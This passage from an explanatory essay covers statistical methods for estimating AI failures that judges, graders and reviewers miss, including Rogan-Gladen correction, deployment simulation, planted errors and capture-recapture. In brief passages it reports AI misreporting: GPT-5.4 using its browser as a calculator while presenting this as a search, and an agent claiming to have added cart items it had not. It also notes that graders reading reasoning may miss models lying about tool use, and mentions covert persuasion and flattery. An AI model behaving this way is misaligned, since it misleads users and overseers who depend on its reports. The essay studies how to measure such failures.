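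In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated checks had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the automated pass-or-fail gate had flagged nothing. Typical defects were ignoring a customer's confirmation of an order and claiming to have added an item that wasn't in the cart. A reviewer has to compare several turns of the conversation to recognise these. The judge model did better with problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language.

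Much of the trouble came from how the company had connected the parts. The judge model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the cart. But its scoring form had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The gate didn't use the scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

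The zero is therefore a result for the whole pipeline and is weak evidence of how well the model can spot errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the judge raised false alarms, so some of its 125 notes may have been wrong. The test program was also weighted towards difficult scenarios, and the checks might have caught a larger share of the problems in ordinary orders.

### Correcting a judge model's failure rate

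If a company knows how often its judge model makes each kind of mistake, it can work back from the share of outputs the judge flags to the share that really failed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. A judge's flags include the failures it catches and the sound outputs it wrongly flags:

*flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

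Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a judge with a specificity of 97% flags 8% of answers. If its sensitivity is 70%, the true failure rate is 0.05 / 0.67, or about 7.5%. If its sensitivity is 40%, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.37, or about 13.5%.

| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 40% |
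|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Failures among them | 522 | 541 |
| Sound answers among them | 278 | 259 |
| Failures the judge missed | 224 | 810 |
| True failure rate | 7.5% | 13.5% |

A company can't tell these two cases apart by having experts check only the flagged answers. That would measure the judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that are justified, which is 65% in the first case and 68% in the second. The judge that misses 60% of failures would look slightly better. To measure sensitivity, the experts also need to check a random sample of the answers the judge passed. In 500 of those, they would find about 12 failures in the first case and 44 in the second. Skipping this step is a form of verification bias.

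An uncorrected judge can also exaggerate failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates the failure rate when fewer than 25% of answers are wrong and understates it above that level. Raw scores therefore make the gap between good and bad systems look smaller than it is.

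### When the correction fails

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction in a study of peer review, where a model classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. In a test on pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its specificity was therefore about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 99%. If a judge with the same test results flagged 8% of a chatbot's answers, the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 8% because of the uncertainty in specificity alone.

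The correction is useless when a judge flags nothing, because the formula then estimates the true rate as zero or less, whatever it actually is. It would have done so for the coffee agent's 100 conversations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that if a check flags nothing, it cannot support an estimate without separate human data.

A weak judge also magnifies every other error. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and failed outputs equally often. In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the estimate by 1.5 points when sensitivity is 70% and by 2.7 points when it is 40%.

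A company that measures a judge's sensitivity once and reuses it for every new model may report progress that hasn't happened. Suppose an old and a new model both fail on 10% of answers, but the new model's errors are more convincing, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 70% to 40%. If the judge's specificity is 97%, the share of answers it flags falls from 9.7% to 6.7%. An analyst who still uses 70% would calculate a failure rate of 5.5% for the new model and wrongly report that errors had almost halved.

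*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an even worse distortion in real data. It compares the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, Qwen's apparent lead grew to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49.

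The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's (J of 0.09 versus 0.38). Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model removed the false lead, but the new interval ran from a 64-point lead for Qwen to a 53-point lead for Gemma. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's J with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### Prediction-powered inference

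A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, measures the judge's average error directly and doesn't need its sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen correction. It works as follows:

1. The judge grades a large number of answers and flags, say, 8% of them.
2. Experts grade a random sample of 500 answers from the same source and find that 14% are failures.
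3. The judge grades the same 500 answers and flags 9%, so in this sample its figure is 5 points too low.
4. Adding those 5 points to the overall 8% gives an estimate of 13%.

The experts' sample alone would have given an estimate of 14%. But the judge flagged a slightly higher share of answers in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual. The method lowers the estimate to account for this.

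Chen and colleagues proved that with large samples, this estimate is more precise than a Rogan–Gladen estimate. Their formulas can also be used to compare both with a plain expert audit. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two judges in the earlier example. These margins apply when experts grade 500 random answers and each judge grades a practically unlimited number.

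| | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±2.3 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.7 | ±5.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 | ±2.8 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge and counting the failures that the experts found. Prediction-powered inference does slightly better. A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with the experts, so if the judge is useless, the estimate is just the experts' own count.

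Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction when they tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. None of the seven gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human judgements alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. Their formula implies that even a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity improves on human judgements alone only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%, and many failures that matter are rarer than 6%.

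One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the failure rate changes. Suppose the company using the less sensitive judge finds that it undercounts failures by 5.5 percentage points when 13.5% of answers are failures, and the failure rate then doubles to 27%. The judge now flags 13% of answers. Adding the old 5.5 points gives only 18.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 27%. But if the new failures are also harder for the judge to recognise, both methods give wrong estimates. The safest course is to have experts grade a fresh random sample from each model and period.

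### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A random audit normally has to wait until people are using a model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for estimating failure rates before release. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply from each and has the new model write another. AI graders then label the new replies. Unlike OpenAI's test of flagged conversations, this method doesn't depend on users noticing a problem.

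In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. It expected 0.07% of replies to contain disallowed sexual content, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and 0.02% to be disallowed replies about mental health, down from 0.03%.

OpenAI can check such forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations after release. For earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically correspond to a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The system card gives a lower median error, a factor of 1.2, from a test in which OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in its own past conversations and compared the results with what it had originally done, so that figure doesn't measure forecasting.

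Some forecasts were much further off. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The later rate was 35.2. They also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 268 to 127 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 322.

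The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed substantially. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to fixable differences between the simulation's software and the live product.

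### What the same grader misses twice

None of these error figures measures how many failures the graders miss. If a grader catches 40% of fabricated facts both before and after release, a forecast of 100 per 100,000 may match the later measurement while the true rate is 250. Williams and colleagues say their rates refer to the output of fixed graders, which OpenAI had validated but which may be imperfect. For misalignment, such as lying about the use of a tool, the graders also read the model's reasoning. If future models' reasoning contains less evidence of misalignment, the graders could miss more failures both before and after release, and the forecasts would still look accurate.

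False alarms also matter when failures are this rare. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag about 10 of every 100,000 sound replies, more than the forecast for harassment. OpenAI could check this fairly easily by having people read the flagged replies. Finding what the graders missed would be much harder. If experts read 1,000 unflagged replies and found no fabricated facts, that result would still be consistent, by the rule of three, with about 300 missed cases per 100,000, nearly as many as the graders found for GPT-5.4.

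The simulation can also be used to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Using about 700,000 real replies, Williams and colleagues calculated that they could detect any new kind that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with a 1 in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that their automated audit detects every behaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for this is one retrospective success, in which the audit found calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1. The researchers suggest stratified sampling for rarer failures.

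### Fallible experts and private conversations

Every method so far treats the experts' verdict as correct, but even careful reviewers miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. Reviewers also raise false alarms. In another batch, they reported 147 suspected problems, and a second check designed to refute them confirmed only 85.

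If experts and a judge model overlook the same convincing errors, the judge will seem more sensitive than it is, and neither correction will recover the failures that both missed. Reviews of hospital records similarly miss injuries that nobody wrote down, so Classen and colleagues regard even their much higher count as a minimum.

Privacy limits which outputs anyone can sample. For its research, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data for improving models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect users, but the remaining conversations may not be typical, since someone with an embarrassing medical question may choose a temporary chat. If 30% of conversations are excluded, and the failure rate is 6% in those and 2% in the rest, the overall rate is 3.2%, but an audit of the remaining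 conversations would find only 2%.

Outside researchers have even less access. They generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so often only the company that built a model has the best evidence about it. OpenAI tested a substitute by regenerating replies in WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is close enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common, but the comparison used OpenAI's own graders, so it misses any failures they miss.

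A company could ask randomly chosen users to let an expert read a single conversation. This would reach some people who normally opt out, but they would probably refuse most often when the conversation was intimate, which is where sycophantic advice is most common.

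## Planted errors and overlapping searches

An estimate from a random audit leaves out any failure that the experts don't recognise. Auditors can estimate how much the experts miss by planting errors in the material and seeing how many they catch, or by having two people search the same material separately and comparing what they find.

Suppose a company plants 200 known errors among an AI system's outputs. Its reviewers, who don't know which errors are planted, catch 120 of them, or 60%. They also find 90 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 90 are 60% of the total:

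*real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors caught = 90 / 0.6 = 150*

The reviewers have therefore missed about 60 real errors. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% margin of about ±26, so the number missed could range from about 35 to 85. Someone also has to confirm that the 90 unplanted finds are errors. If 15 of them turn out to be false alarms, the estimated total falls to 125.

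The idea of planting errors came to software testing from air defence. Operators of SAGE, an American radar system, watched their screens for hours, and artificial signals helped keep them alert. In 1971 Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs in programs in a similar way, mainly to train and motivate programmers. Harlan Mills of IBM usually gets the credit for using the share of planted bugs that testers found to estimate how many real bugs remained.

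### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Many airports plant errors during live work with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A security officer who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. At many European airports, officers who catch too few projected weapons must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

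In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether these scores reflect an officer's ability to find real weapons. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Officers with higher scores also did better in the covert tests, so the scores are useful for comparing officers. But officers caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who scores 90% should not be expected to detect 90% of real threats.

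If reviewers catch planted errors slightly more often than real ones, the estimate can leave out most of the real errors they missed. If they find 90 real errors and catch 90% of the planted ones, the estimate is 100 real errors, of which they missed 10. But if they catch only 79% of real errors, there are about 114, and they missed about 24.

Projected weapons can be easier to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software added the weapon to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the weapon to a bag. Officers could learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

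Officers may also come to recognise the images. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over the four years, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images annually. The officers may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, if a company reused its planted errors, its estimate of missed failures would fall as reviewers learned to recognise them, even if the reviewers were no better at finding real errors.

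Airports use the scores to assess and train officers, but could hardly use them to estimate how many bombs officers miss. The estimate would depend on dividing the number of real bombs found by the catch rate. Real bombs are so rare that an airport may find none in a year, and the result would then be zero whatever the catch rate. Planted errors can therefore show that a search is weak even when too few real errors are found to estimate how many it missed.

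### Planted errors in tests of AI

Researchers have tested how well people catch errors planted in AI output. In *EduPanel*, experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those two points off. Suppose a company planted only four-point errors, and its reviewers then found 58 real errors, all two points off. At these rates, the company would estimate a total of about 105 errors, when the true number was about 200.

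Other experiments use AI models as the reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too basic to be useful for comparing models. For a harder set, Litvak also deleted important information, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best of 11 AI systems then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. A catch rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the experimenter makes the test.

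Together the 11 systems caught 93 of the errors, and all seven they missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer might have asked about the missing statement, but the paper had no wrong sentence to notice.

Litvak suggests estimating the real number of errors separately for each type. If AI systems catch 10% of planted errors of some type, there are probably ten times as many real ones as they find. Litvak points out that this fails for any type that no system can catch, because the catch rate and the number of errors found are both zero. The experiment didn't measure false alarms.

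*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides nearly all the figures needed for a full estimate of the mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers built an error checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 of these papers, where it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. They checked 316 of the flags by hand and found that 83.2% were real mistakes. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 mistakes they had planted in their own papers. Combining these figures gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper.

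Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation and describe the checker's count only as a conservative lower estimate. Their caution is reasonable because the planted mistakes came from five papers, and the checker's catch rate ranged from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematics. The 83.2% figure comes from papers where the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so it may not apply to the rest.

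Realistic errors are hard to make. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with subtle, clear and blatant errors, plus clean copies to measure false alarms, but acknowledges that the mix may not match the errors in real papers. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model wrote contradictions into papers, and human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 fit poorly with the surrounding sentences. A reviewer could spot such a passage without understanding what was wrong with it. A company could instead plant real errors from its own records, but somebody once noticed those errors, so they too are probably easier to find than average.

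Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can make reviewers more alert. In the example at the start of this section, the 200 planted errors more than doubled the number in the material. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, avoided this by slowly adding cases to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in normal work than in a session of the same 100 cases, where half had cancer. A company that plants many errors in a single afternoon will probably overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch on an ordinary day.

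All these experiments measured how many planted errors people or AI models catch. Using a catch rate to estimate the total number of failures in a deployed AI system is still largely a proposal.

### Ethical limits in medicine

No gun gets onto the plane when an airport officer misses a projected image of one, but a patient may take a wrong dose if a doctor misses it in a message where it was planted as a test. Catching a planted error can also cause harm if nobody reveals in time that it was planted. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* presents a hypothetical case in which hackers add a fake nodule to a chest X-ray. The radiologist spots it, and the patient has an unnecessary biopsy with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung. A fake nodule that a hospital added as a test could lead to the same biopsy.

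A hospital could reduce the danger by planting errors only in the records of invented patients, or by using software that reveals the planted error and blocks the message as soon as the doctor approves the draft. But the software could fail, and the test would still take time the doctor could have spent on a patient. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* argues for testing AI message tools in an isolated system, where mistakes can't reach patients.

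Simulations avoid the risk but are less realistic. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, medical students acted out five medical visits containing 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, and the researchers checked whether AI note-taking software copied the mistakes into its notes. This kind of test can reveal weaknesses in the software, but not how carefully a busy doctor would read the notes.

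### Estimating missed errors from two searches

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of errors without planting any. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share is marked. To count errors, two reviewers search the same material independently. The material contains an unknown number of errors, *N*. Reviewer A finds *n*₁ of them and reviewer B finds *n*₂, including *m* that both find.

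If the searches are independent, B should find the same share of A's errors as of all errors:

*m / n₁ = n₂ / N*

Rearranging gives:

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

For example, if A finds 60 errors, B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they have found 80, so about 20 remain. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with suggesting this formula for two proofreaders and justifies it with a mathematical model of how they work.

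*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies related methods to deaths in Gaza and lists the assumptions behind the simple version. The population must not change between searches, the searches must be independent, every case must be equally likely to be found, and cases must be matched correctly between the lists. A company can meet some of these conditions by giving both reviewers the same outputs and keeping their notes separate, but it can't make every error equally easy to find.

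Suppose there are 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones. Reviewer A catches 60% of the easy errors, Reviewer B catches 50%, and each catches 10% of the hard ones. The table shows the expected results.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by A | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found by B | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by both | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Found by at least one | 80 | 19 | 99 |
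| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 135 |

The combined estimate is 70 × 60 / 31, or about 135, but the true total is 200. By that estimate, the reviewers missed 36 errors, when they actually missed 101. The two reviewers agree often because they find the same easy errors, and the more they agree, the fewer remaining errors the formula estimates. Convincing AI errors would produce this pattern, since an answer that looks right to one reviewer will often look right to the other.

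Separate estimates for easy and hard errors would give the correct total in this example, but they would be unreliable in practice. On average, the reviewers would find only one hard error in common, and they would have a 37% chance of finding none, which would make the formula divide by zero. Someone would also have to decide which errors were hard.

If the reviewers have different strengths, the estimate can be much too high. Suppose A catches 60% of 100 wrong numbers and 10% of 100 omissions, while B does the reverse. Each finds 70 errors, but they have only 12 in common, so the formula gives 408 errors instead of 200. This could happen if a company paired a human reviewer with an AI model, or paired two models that tend to catch different things.

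Capture–recapture appears to be largely untried on AI failures, but the coffee-ordering study by Zhang, Wang and Lei provides suitable numbers. Its two reviewers flagged 15 and 9 conversations, with 8 in common. The formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 that at least one reviewer flagged. This small gap doesn't rule out many missed defects, because the estimate would be the same if both reviewers had overlooked another 20 subtle ones.

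With more than two searches, researchers can use a formula that Anne Chao published in 1984. If *f*₁ errors have turned up exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, then at least about *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) remain unseen. For example, if 30 errors were found once and 15 were found twice, at least about 30 remain unseen. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how many useful changes to a language model's prompt a search has not yet found, rather than how many failures. It notes that the estimate tends to be too low and covers only what the same search process could eventually find. The estimate therefore leaves out errors that no reviewer would ever recognise.

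### What duplicate reports reveal

Reports from the public pose an extra difficulty, because a lack of reports may mean either that little went wrong or that people stayed silent. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, distinguished between the two for city problems such as fallen trees by using repeat reports, since several people often report the same tree.

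The first report shows that the problem exists. The researchers then count how many more reports arrive before the city inspects the tree, and divide that count by the number of days observed to get the reporting rate, λ. They exclude the first report because every tree in the records has at least one. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ days, and the chance that nobody reports a problem lasting *T* days is *e*^(−λ*T*).

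Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 reported problems, and every problem lasts ten days.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported problems | 100 | 100 |
| Further reports per problem per day | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average wait for an initial report | 5 days | 20 days |
| Share of problems nobody reports | 14% | 61% |
| Estimated problems | 116 | 254 |

The neighbourhoods' complaints look identical, but B probably has more than twice as many problems. Liu and colleagues estimated only the reporting delays, because estimating the total number of problems also requires knowing how long they last. In New York, they estimated that a hazardous tree of a given type went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting rates were higher in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates.

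The simple model did not fit the real data perfectly. Many problems drew no further reports, so the researchers added a separate allowance for these, which came to about two thirds of cases. They also checked their method against data from storms, for which they knew roughly when trees had fallen.

The method requires a city to record duplicates and people to report independently. Liu and colleagues say that it works mainly for public problems, and not easily for private ones such as food poisoning, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. Most chatbot failures are even more private, because only one person sees the answer. Duplicates could arise if an airline's chatbot gave every customer the same wrong refund rule. Liu and colleagues mention software bugs as another possible use, but they tested the method only on city complaints, so its use on AI failures would be untested.

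Even for a shared fault, duplicate reports would measure only how readily people report the kinds of fault that somebody has already reported. If the wrong refund rule sounded reasonable to every customer, nobody would report it and there would be no duplicates to count. News coverage could also prompt a burst of complaints, making people seem much more willing to report than they had been before.

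### Finding patterns of harm in reports

Reports may show which groups a system harms most even if they can't show how often it fails. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a group makes up 20% of users but files 35% of reports, which is 1.75 times its share of users. If its members report at most 1.25 times as often as average for the same amount of harm, their risk of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

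The calculation depends on that limit of 1.25, which reports alone can't confirm. It can also miss a group whose members seldom notice failures. If novices suffer twice as much harm as the average user but are half as likely to report it, their share of reports will match their share of users, and the test won't detect the extra harm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues designed the test to run continuously as reports arrive, while limiting the chance of a false alarm across all groups. They tried it on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. The test identified men aged 18 to 29 as over-represented after 34 to 69 reports, depending on the version. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, so the task was easier than discovering an unknown harm.

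Dai and colleagues also used real mortgage decisions with simulated complaints to see whether the test could find groups whose financially healthy applicants were often refused. When applicants with weaker finances complained more, the test raised alarms sooner but picked out groups that had suffered less. They did not try the test on reports about a deployed AI system.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose public systems for collecting reports about a particular AI product, looking for patterns and acting on them. They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. People often complain on social media instead, which drew attention to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 because the examples were funny, alarming and easy to share. Complaints about a dull failure that affects a small group are unlikely to spread like that.

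The proposal leaves open how to deal with uneven reporting. An organisation could use the reports without adjustment, assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary, or gather other evidence, for example by verifying some of the reports. It could also accept reports from people close to the user. If a chatbot keeps telling someone they are a "chosen one", that person may be delighted with it and never complain, but their partner could report it.

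Hospitals have begun to collect such reports on a smaller scale. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses doctors' feedback on AI note-taking software in real use at one institution. Much of the feedback was unrelated to safety, and some doctors may be more likely than others to send feedback. Doctors may also correct an error without reporting it. A hospital could find many of those corrections by comparing the AI's drafts with the notes that doctors signed, but it would miss the errors that doctors overlooked, because those would be in both versions.

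## Turning undetected failures into an estimate of harm

Audits, planted errors and overlapping searches can estimate how many failures people missed, but many of those failures harm nobody. To compare two AI systems by the harm they do, a company also needs to know how much harm a typical missed failure causes. It could be less than the harm from a failure the user catches, or far more.

### Whether an unnoticed failure is a harm

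Many unnoticed failures are trivial, or nobody acts on them. Someone who reads a wrong date for a medieval battle and forgets it an hour later has lost nothing. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors checked 356 notes that AI software had drafted from their conversations with patients and rated each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. About a third of the notes contained an error that posed some risk, but only 19 (5.3%) contained one that posed a serious risk. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. In a survey of British GPs, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 73 of 141 users of such software considered its errors insignificant or minor.

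However, doctors had noticed all the errors in the pilot and the survey, so the ratings may not apply to errors they missed. A plausible wrong dose is harder to notice and more dangerous than an obvious slip, which is often harmless.

Unnoticed failures can also do more damage because nobody corrects them. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide kept taking it for three months. An error in a medical record can last much longer, since later doctors may treat it as fact. The simulated visits contained 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports that one AI note-taking product copied 11 of them into its notes and another copied 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one product copied eight and the other copied all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language has little chance of spotting these.

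False beliefs can persist in the same way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that had been told to argue either for or against it. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, and participants rated them as more informative than models that argued against it. A later correction reversed the effect, but people who don't know that a chatbot misled them have no reason to look for a correction.

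A loss doesn't depend on anyone discovering it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a person that they don't qualify for a benefit, they lose the money even if they never find out the chatbot was wrong.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Influence that people don't notice can still be small. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

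Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. In an earlier British experiment on open persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded as much, about 8 would still be left.

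The experiment shows that hidden influence in fairly ordinary use can have little overall effect, and Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk of AI persuasion to democracies. But the experiment can't show that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length, because the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often.

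This result is a good reason not to assume that every unnoticed failure is serious, but it applies only to opinions on one policy. A person whose views on taxation don't change after eight weeks of hints may still take the wrong dose of a medicine after reading one sentence.

### The break-even cost

If unnoticed failures can cost either more or less than noticed ones, an estimate of harm has to price them separately:

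*expected harm = noticed failures × their average cost + unnoticed failures × their average cost*

In the earlier example, systems A and B each gave a million answers. A had 30,000 noticed failures and 20,000 unnoticed ones, and B had 8,000 noticed and 32,000 unnoticed. The table counts the harm from one noticed failure as 1.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Harm from A | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|
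| 0.5 | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 1.83 | 66,667 | 66,667 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 104,000 |
| 10 | 230,000 | 328,000 |

B has 22,000 fewer noticed failures than A but 12,000 more unnoticed ones, so it does more harm overall if an unnoticed failure is more than 22,000 / 12,000, or about 1.8, times as harmful as a noticed one. To choose between the systems, the company only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 1.8, not exactly how harmful each kind of failure is.

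The break-even point assumes that an average unnoticed failure does the same harm in both systems, which may be wrong. If B's extra unnoticed failures are mostly minor, its average could be 2 units of harm while A's is 3. B would then do 72,000 units of harm and A 90,000.

Averages are also hard to estimate when a few failures cause most of the harm. Suppose a noticed failure wastes five minutes of the user's time, while 90% of unnoticed failures waste none, 9% waste ten minutes and 1% waste twenty hours. The average unnoticed failure then wastes 12.9 minutes, 2.6 times as much as a noticed one, so B does more harm even though nine in ten unnoticed failures are harmless. But if only half of that 1% waste twenty hours and the other half waste none, the average drops to 6.9 minutes. The ratio is then 1.4, and A does more harm.

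In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and note this same pattern in AI agents, where most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A company that followed up 400 unnoticed failures would expect to find four twenty-hour losses in the first case and two in the second, which is too small a difference to use for choosing a system.

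### How severity weights change a comparison

Weights can also change how large the gap between real AI models appears. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 orthodontics questions, without web access. By the loosest definition, 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, while their rates of potentially harmful answers ranged only from 10% to 16%. Unverifiable citations accounted for most of the difference in hallucination rates.

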